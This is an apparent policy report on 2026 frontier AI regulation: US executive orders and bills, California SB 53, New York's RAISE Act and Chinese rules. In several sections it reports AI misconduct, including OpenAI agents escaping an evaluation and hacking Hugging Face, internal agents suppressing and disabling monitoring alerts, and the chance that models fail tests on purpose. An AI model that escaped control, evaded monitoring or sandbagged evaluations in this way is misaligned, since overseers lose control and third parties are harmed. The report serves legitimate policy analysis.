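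The first was to build a classified set of tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the job went to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, NIST, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the NSA has the final say on which models qualify. Using tests avoids one weakness of a compute threshold, which could miss a small model that is good at hacking.

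The second was a voluntary framework for early government access. A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can let the government examine it for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who also get the model before launch. The partners can use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have it. According to Arnold & Porter, the 30 days come before the partners get access, not just before the public release. An earlier draft of the order, which the president abandoned in May, had allowed 90 days.

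The order gives the government no power to block a release. It expressly rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as quoted in *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*. If the NSA found on day 20 that a model could break into power stations, officials could warn the developer and ask it to wait, but the order would not let them require a delay. The order binds only the agencies, so a company cannot breach it.

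Companies may still feel some pressure to take part. Skadden advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days, and thought the framework could become the basis for more substantial oversight. Developers also have reason to cooperate if they want federal contracts or a say in which partners get their models first.

### The unpublished framework

The administration met its deadline of 1 August. Two days later an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the tests and the thresholds were classified. The White House also withheld the framework itself from the public, although it was not classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

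The White House framework for testing AI models was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, had already sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. The government soon handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had blacked out nearly everything of substance, leaving little beyond the names of two officials involved.

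The two sides then reached an agreement, but it did not produce the framework. As of early November, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had told the group in a letter that it would not release key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Good security reasons exist for keeping the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass, or to fail if failing meant avoiding the "covered" label. Models can also search for the answers, as OpenAI's agent did in July when it broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. A foreign government might also learn from a published threshold which attacks American networks cannot yet withstand.

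That argument applies mainly to the tests. An attacker learns nothing useful from knowing how a company applies, who sees its model, how long officials have to respond or how a company can dispute their decision. The administration seems to accept this distinction in part, since it classified the tests but not the framework. The government could publish the rules without publishing the tests, as schools do with exams.

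Secrecy also harms competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the text published. A small developer cannot prepare for a procedure that only its largest rivals have read. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, told Marcus that secret criteria are "fertile ground for corruption". Nobody has shown that officials have favoured a company under the framework, but outsiders would struggle to find out if they had.

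### The federal testing centre

The government's main body for civilian AI testing is a small unit inside NIST. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Companies work with the centre voluntarily, and it has no power to demand a model or fine anyone. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. The centre signs agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, focusing on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models for hidden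 backdoors and recently assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

The centre must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This task could conflict with its testing, because an official who finds a dangerous flaw in an American model would give the European Union a reason to regulate it. Nothing suggests that the centre has held back a finding to avoid this.

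Congress gave the centre about $15 million a year, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). A very large developer can spend hundreds of times as much on AI development in a year. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

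Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help run the centre. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described officials whom the administration had asked to report informally to a White House office. Cairncross's office also refused to release the documents on the testing framework.

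A reasonable argument for the move is that a model that can attack power grids concerns several agencies, and somebody has to coordinate them. The president made a similar choice on 4 October, when he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). But outsiders have less reason to trust a test result if the people who produce it answer to politicians who also promote the industry. The centre has also stopped publishing the research that would have let other experts check its work.

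### Two drafts of a federal law

House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed making some of this compulsory. They released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. In July, after seven weeks of comments, they introduced a revised version of its core as the FRONTIER Act. Both versions borrow heavily from state laws, including the safety disclosure laws of California and New York.

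| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Large frontier developers | Three tiers, set by training compute, revenue and spending |
| Outside checks | Audits and a licensed verifier for every large developer | A yearly audit for large developers, and a licensed verifier as well for very large ones |
| Incident reports | To federal and state regulators | To the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and to law enforcement within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
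| Power to stop a model | Court injunctions against companies that break the rules | The same injunctions, plus emergency orders from the Secretary of Commerce |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation | No protection |
| State laws displaced | Those that specifically regulate the development of models, for three years | Those on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk, with no end date |

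The June draft would have put CAISI in charge and raised its budget to $100 million a year. The FRONTIER Act would give the job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint.

Another House bill from July, the AI Kill Switch Act, deals only with stopping models. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. It would require the most advanced developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their models, and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

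### Who falls into which tier

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. Any company that has trained or started training such a model is in the lowest tier, and must publish a report on each model at release and tell the government about critical safety incidents.

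A company is "large" if, over the past three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, and "very large" if it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. A large company must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for a yearly audit.

A company must exceed both figures to reach a tier, so one that spends heavily but sells little can avoid the stricter requirements. A start-up that had spent $12 billion on training but sold only $40 million of services might have one of the most capable models in the world, yet it would be in the lowest tier, which requires no published framework, audit or verifier. Some leading laboratories do spend years on research before selling much.

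The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if better algorithms make it possible to build dangerous models that fall below them. Lowering them would require Congress to act, whereas the European Commission can lower the EU's thresholds itself.

### What a verifier would have to decide

The yearly audit checks whether a company did what its own framework promised. Auditors can use ordinary auditing methods, comparing the company's documents with its conduct. A company with a weak framework could still pass every year, but federal minimum requirements would limit how weak the framework could be.

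The licensed verifier would have the harder task of judging whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. It would see unredacted records and report at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to answer the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether the answer was adequate. The public would get a redacted copy of the report. These requirements go further than the EU's Code of Practice, which excuses a company that searched for an outside evaluator and found none.

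The verifier must apply a standard called "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A model meets it if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a verifier expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and sees a 1% chance that it will cause $1 trillion in damage. The average loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 6%, the average loss is $60 billion and the model fails. No one knows how to tell a 1% chance from a 6% chance for an event that has never happened. The verifier would also have to estimate the benefits, and the developer has a strong incentive to be optimistic about them. The test also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. People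 accept this trade-off for cars and medicines, but it is harder to accept when the people at risk did not choose the product.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, makes the related objection that the audits and risk evaluations in a federal plan published by OpenAI rely on methods that do not yet exist. The FRONTIER Act deals with this problem by having would-be verifiers propose their own methods, which the Under Secretary approves or rejects. This is more flexible than writing tests into a statute, but it does not guarantee that anyone will propose a good method. Very large developers need a verifier only from one year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one that can take on a client, so the duty never starts if nobody qualifies or a reluctant official licenses nobody.

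### Incident reports and emergency orders

A developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened. These incidents include theft of a model, loss of control over it, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

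OpenAI's escaped agent would probably have qualified as a loss of control under the bill. Anthropic's incidents are less clear, since its models did roughly what their testers had asked and the company had left them connected to the internet. The bill does not define "loss of control", so a developer could argue either way. It avoids the European dispute over research because its incident and emergency provisions cover models that a company has never released.

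The largest difference from current federal policy is the emergency power, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. If both used all their time, five days would remain to issue a final order, which could last up to 90 days and be renewed on fresh findings.

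A company that defies an order could owe $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully breaks one could go to prison for up to ten years. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order was issued. A company wrongly shut down could therefore lose six weeks of business before an ordinary challenge reached a judge. That loss is serious, but a slower procedure would do little to stop a model that was already escaping.

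The bill would also make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from improvised orders, but it would interfere with the AI Kill Switch Act, which would empower a different department, unless Congress wrote the two laws to fit together.

### The argument over preemption

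*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, presents the sponsors' case for a "uniform national standard" to prevent a patchwork of state rules. So far, state rules on frontier safety do not vary much. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found the same four measures for developers recurring in American and foreign legislation, including a published safety framework. This overlap weakens the complaint that developers face contradictory duties, but it also makes a federal version easier to write, and one regulator would still be cheaper to deal with than several.

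The June draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, but not laws on the use of AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. It would have overridden a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The draft met opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

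The FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would displace only state duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, so the training-data law would probably survive. State attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue companies for penalties. The change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, according to a press release copied by Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety group, still objected to the preemption in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

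It also said that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. That is slightly overstated, because the bill lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially. But an employee who knew that her company was ignoring its own framework would have no way to report it before an incident occurred, and the company could fire her without breaking this law.

The bill's timing gives opponents of preemption a stronger argument. State laws would lose their force as soon as the president signed the bill, but large developers would not have to publish a federal framework for another year, and the verifiers would come later still. In the meantime, California could not enforce its own publication requirement. Adding a line to the bill that postpones preemption until the federal duties begin would fix this.

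A second problem is that the preemption covers more companies than the federal duties do. The duties apply to companies that have trained a model above 10²⁶ operations, but the ban on state rules protects anyone who builds an AI model. If a smaller model turned out to be capable of advising on bioweapons, federal law would not require its developer to publish anything about that risk, and no state could require it either. The June draft's preemption would at least have expired after three years, which would have forced Congress to revisit the question.

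The scope of the ban is also uncertain, because it covers state laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and a state could argue that a duty already in force is not new. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the target, so the sponsors evidently mean to include existing laws. If Congress passed the bill as written, the states and the developers would probably spend the first year arguing in court about the meaning of "new".

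### What changes in January 2027

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text the next day, but it has to start over in committee. If the November 2026 elections change control of a chamber, the new majority will choose that chamber's committee chairs, who decide which bills get a hearing.

A new majority in Congress could affect the secret testing framework sooner than it could pass a law. Committees can subpoena documents, and the Freedom of Information Act exemptions that let agencies withhold records from the public do not apply to Congress. The White House could still claim executive privilege, and the courts can take years to settle such a dispute.

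The executive orders stay in force whichever party controls Congress. The president can veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. A federal safety law before 2029 therefore needs either his signature or many votes from his own party. Because he wants state laws displaced, supporters of a strict federal law will probably have to accept some preemption to pass it.

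## California and New York: compulsory safety disclosure

While Congress debated a federal safety law, California and New York passed their own. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, but neither sets a minimum level of safety.

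SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 included baseline safety standards and a "kill switch" for models. Newsom then asked a group of experts for a new policy, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. They recommended the approach that *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examines for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Under this approach, companies design their own precautions, because they have most of the technical expertise, and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies get the power to check their claims.

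New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced the original text with one that copies much of California's law word for word. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes.

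### Which companies the laws cover

Both laws define a frontier model by the same compute threshold as the FRONTIER Act, 10²⁶ operations. Any company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". It is a "large" one if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Only large developers have to write a safety framework. A smaller frontier developer must still publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clauses in both laws apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that ignores these duties can't be fined under them. The imaginary start-up that spent $12 billion on training but sold only $40 million of services would be in this position, unless a richer company controlled it.

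California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature by 1 January 2027 whether to update these definitions. The legislature would have to change the law to update them.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The laws are about "catastrophic risk", which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the California statute, defines in detail. The scale of harm is the same as in the FRONTIER Act: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the incident must involve a model that has done one of the following:

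- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The definition leaves out harm from information that people could easily have found elsewhere. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

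The words "single incident" exclude harm spread across separate incidents. If a model contributed to one death in each of 200 unrelated accidents, the total would be four times the threshold, but none of the accidents would meet it.

### The framework and the reports on new models

A large developer's framework must cover ten topics, including its thresholds for deciding whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, its protection of unreleased models against theft, and the risks of using its models internally. California requires the company to describe how it "approaches" these topics, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which leaves less room for a vague answer.

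The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report. Smaller developers need only list the release date, supported languages, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They can leave out trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but they must describe the kind of information they removed, explain why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

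Large developers also assess the risks of models they use internally, but the public does not see these assessments. Companies send summaries to the state, normally every three months, and the state keeps them confidential. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required companies to disclose these risks publicly, according to the California Legislature.

### A weak threshold, faithfully kept

Both laws let the state enforce a company's own framework against it. A large developer can owe a penalty if it fails to publish the framework, departs from it, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about following it. The attorney general can check compliance by comparing what the company wrote with what it did.

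Suppose a company tests whether its model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Its framework treats the model as dangerous only if it succeeds in 90% of simulated attempts. The model succeeds in 60%. The company publishes that result and releases the model with no extra safeguards.

The developer has probably not broken either law, because it published a threshold, ran the test, disclosed the result and followed its framework. The attorney general could argue that a 90% threshold cannot "identify" a model that "could pose a catastrophic risk", as the statute requires, and that the framework therefore does not comply. That argument is reasonable, but the statute sets no numerical threshold, so a judge would have to decide what level of danger is unacceptable.

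Suppose a second company has a model with the same result, but its framework sets the threshold at 50% and promises extra safeguards above that level. If it releases the model without them, it has broken the law and could owe up to $1 million. The two companies released equally dangerous models in the same way, but only the one with the stricter framework is liable. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to recommend high thresholds and vague promises.

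The second company could also have raised its threshold to 90% the day before the release. It would have had to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, but could have done so after customers already had the model.

The ban on false statements limits this somewhat. If the first company announced that its model posed no serious biological risk, the attorney general could compare that claim with the 60% result. The company would then need to show that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

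### Incidents, deadlines and penalties

The two laws differ most in how quickly companies must report incidents, and in what New York asks of a company before it operates there:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that it happened |
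| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Registration | None | A disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years, and a share of the office's costs |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act |

A company that discovered an incident on 1 March would have until 4 March to tell New York and until 16 March to tell California. The EU's Code of Practice allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

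Under the text the New York Legislature adopted, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement names the company's main owners and three people who will answer officials' questions. The requirement is closer to registering a business than to getting a licence, because the statement does not have to show that the model is safe. Developers also pay a fee, which gives New York money for supervision that does not depend on the state budget.

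The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of $500 million, the minimum revenue for a large developer, while the EU can fine a company 3% of its worldwide turnover. An earlier version of SB 53 set the maximum at $10 million.

### Who can blow the whistle

SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a breach of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses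 it.

The whistleblower protection does not cover contractors, whom lawmakers removed from the bill late in the process. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported criticism that the late amendments left too few people eligible.

Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law if they report a breach of SB 53, but their protection is weaker when a company is doing something dangerous but legal. SB 53 would protect a safety researcher at the company with the 90% threshold who warned the attorney general about the model. A salesperson who reported the same test results would have a much weaker claim, because the company had followed its own framework and so there was no breach to report.

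### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, made the first detailed accusation under SB 53. In September 2026 it alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year (Forlini and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Fortune).

In May OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires. The company committed to assessing each new model for four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would place the model in one of three tiers for each risk, with different safeguards for each tier. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but did not publish the tiers for any of them.

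The law requires a large developer to publish a summary of the assessments it carried out under its framework, with the results. If OpenAI assigned the tiers but kept them private, it may have broken that duty. If it never assigned them, it may have departed from its framework, which is a separate violation.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had evaluated the models under an older internal document, its Preparedness Framework, and described the newer framework as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations. This defence is plausible for cyberattacks, because OpenAI published a rating for Astra of "critical", the highest level. It is weaker for loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the older document contains no assessment of that risk, and OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test two months before it released Astra.

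Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, described the law's approach to Fortune: "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." His group could argue that tiers were missing only because OpenAI had promised them in its published rules.

Even if a court agreed with the Midas Project and counted each release as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. As of early December 2026, the attorney general does not appear to have sought any penalty under SB 53.

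### The attack that fell below the threshold

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The attack looks like the kind of event an incident-reporting law is meant to cover, but California concluded that it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The reason is the statute's definition of a "critical safety incident", which has four categories. Theft of a model or tampering with it, and loss of control of a model, count only if someone is killed or hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it involves more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

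Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the deception category could have applied. A lawyer could argue that the test was designed to provoke hacking rather than deception of OpenAI, and that agents able to break into another company's network had shown a greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could reply that its agents were cheating on an exam and had caused limited damage. The office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, considers it unclear whether any of the year's incidents had to be reported.

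A later discovery seems closer to meeting the definition. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The discovery did not come from a test of the agents' hacking skills. Whether it materially increased the risk of a catastrophe is still debatable.

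Outsiders cannot find out whether OpenAI reported either event to the state, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must start publishing yearly summaries in 2027, but these will cover only reported incidents, combine them, and leave out names.

### Lawsuits under older laws

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. He also alleges that OpenAI missed signs of the escape for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging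 Face told it.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint describes about 700 agents attacking the platform over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Bonta got the higher figure through an investigation using subpoenas, and he accuses the company of still withholding details.

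OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July and to its stronger safeguards.

Bonta's choice of law makes sense because SB 53 has no rule on how securely a company must test its models and allows only monetary penalties. Under the older laws, a judge can order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits. Their fines are lower, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, so it would take 200 violations by each to reach $1 million.

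Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and New York's act expressly creates no private right to sue. Four non-profit groups, including Public Citizen, therefore also used the Unfair Competition Law when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins by quoting the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

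The complaint shows how a company's statements can be used as evidence against it. But the warnings at the start of the complaint come from interviews, blog posts, a research paper and a share offering, none of which SB 53 required.

### How much companies disclosed before the law

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a rough picture of how much developers disclosed before SB 53 took effect. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about what it discloses, from the sources of its training data to how people use its models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) reports that the average score fell to 40, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall in the average may come from changes to the questions and the companies scored.

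SB 53 will probably not raise these scores much. Companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, and how people used their models and with what effects, and SB 53 does not require them to publish any of this. A separate California law covers training data. The index also measures openness rather than safety, so a company that had done almost no testing could still score 100 if it disclosed that in full.

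SB 53 also does not require large developers to have anyone outside the company check their test results. They must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but they can lawfully report that none did.

### Whether disclosure is enough without a minimum

Critics of SB 53 object that publishing a weak framework does not make a model safer. Lawmakers also removed a requirement for yearly outside audits from 2030, which was in an earlier draft, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The audits would have been one of the main checks on whether companies follow their frameworks. New York's final act has no audits either, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Because the California audits would have tested whether a company followed its own protocols, they would have caught the second company in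 the example above but not the first.

Ziosi and colleagues argue that lawmakers who set technical limits too early may lock in rules that do not work, while those who wait for certainty leave the public exposed. They defend the law as a way out of this dilemma because compulsory disclosure produces evidence for better rules later. Supporters can add that written promises create legal liability and let customers, journalists and rivals put pressure on a company.

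The first year partly supports this defence. The Midas Project found the missing tiers by reading what OpenAI had published, at almost no cost to the state. But the most important facts of the year came out in other ways. Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own systems, and the attorney general's investigation found more than 80 incidents. The political pressure also came mostly from the attack. In August, the month after its agents escaped, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

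So the critics seem right that disclosure does little about a company with low standards, and the supporters are right that it makes broken promises much easier to find. The reporting duty would be the easiest part to repair, because lawmakers could require companies to report every agent that escapes without first agreeing on a safe score in a bioweapons test. Setting a minimum safety level is harder because someone would have to choose that score.

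On the first day of California's new legislative session in December 2026, Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1, which would require companies to report loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face attack, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). The bill would also lower the threshold for a catastrophe from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, and let a state agency shut down models in an emergency. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the bill that Newsom vetoed, supports amending the law. Newsom's administration has since recommended baseline safety standards and a kill switch, both of which were in the bill he vetoed.

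The bill is one of 21 on AI that lawmakers introduced that day, and it can move forward when the legislature returns in January. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that if Congress passed a law displacing state rules, some of the proposals could conflict with it.

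## China: numerical content tests, labels and registration

China sets a minimum score for a model's safety, unlike California and New York. Under a Chinese national standard, at least 90% of a chatbot's sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks. Most of those risks concern what the chatbot says, from insults to sedition, and hardly any concern what a very capable model could do. The standard is part of a system of tests, labels and registration that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has built since 2022. In its plans, the government also pushes companies and officials to use AI as widely as possible.

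### Targets for adoption

The State Council, China's cabinet, adopted the "AI Plus" initiative on 21 August 2025. The policy aims to spread AI through six fields, including science, industry and government. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated it as *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The policy calls for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It does not define this rate, so an official could count companies that have bought an agent, whether or not anyone uses it.

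China's legislature passed the current five-year plan, which runs to 2030, on 12 March 2026. The plan promises "extraordinary measures" to make the country a leader in AI and other technologies, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). The plan's table of main indicators marks each one as binding or "anticipatory". The target for core digital industries to grow from 10.5% of the economy in 2024 to 12.5% in 2030 is anticipatory, while the targets for grain and carbon emissions are binding. AI has no indicator of its own.

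Neither plan requires private companies to do anything, but five-year plans shape officials' incentives and budgets, as *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) explains. AI Plus directs every province and ministry to adapt it to local conditions. It calls for more public funding, state investment and government purchasing. Shanghai, Shenzhen and other cities also subsidise computing with vouchers that cover part of a company's bill. A related plan for manufacturing calls for 1,000 "benchmark enterprises", according to CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*.

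Rebecca Arcesati of the think tank MERICS warns in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that such a wholehearted embrace of AI does not guarantee success. One risk is that adoption targets reward officials for installing AI where it is of little use.

China may also start using export rules to steer the industry. On 16 October 2026, the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The draft would restrict deploying certain models abroad, but not foreigners' access to them through a website or app. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases, which is consistent with AI Plus's support for open-source models.

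### Registration and filing

Since March 2022, companies have had to file recommendation algorithms with the CAC if they could shape public opinion or mobilise people, such as one that ranks stories in a news feed. Companies must file within ten working days of launching a service, reporting the algorithm's type and where they use it, and submitting their own assessment of the risks.

The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, also require a security assessment for chatbots and similar services that have this kind of influence. In practice, officials examine and test a model before they accept its filing, so for a public chatbot the filing works much like a licence. A company that builds an app on another company's filed model usually goes through a simpler registration.

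These measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. A laboratory that uses its own model only internally does not have to file it, even if the model has dangerous abilities. The measures rely on other laws for fines and other penalties, though officials can suspend a service.

A filing gives the regulator information about a system but does not explain to a customer why she was refused. Under China's Personal Information Protection Law, which has applied since November 2021, she can demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on her rights, and can reject such a decision if it was made by automated means alone. The right to an explanation resembles the one CK used against the credit scorer in Austria.

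### Labels that people and software can read

Rules in force since September 2025 require labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. A visible label marks the content as AI-generated, and a hidden label in the file's metadata identifies the company that provided the generator.

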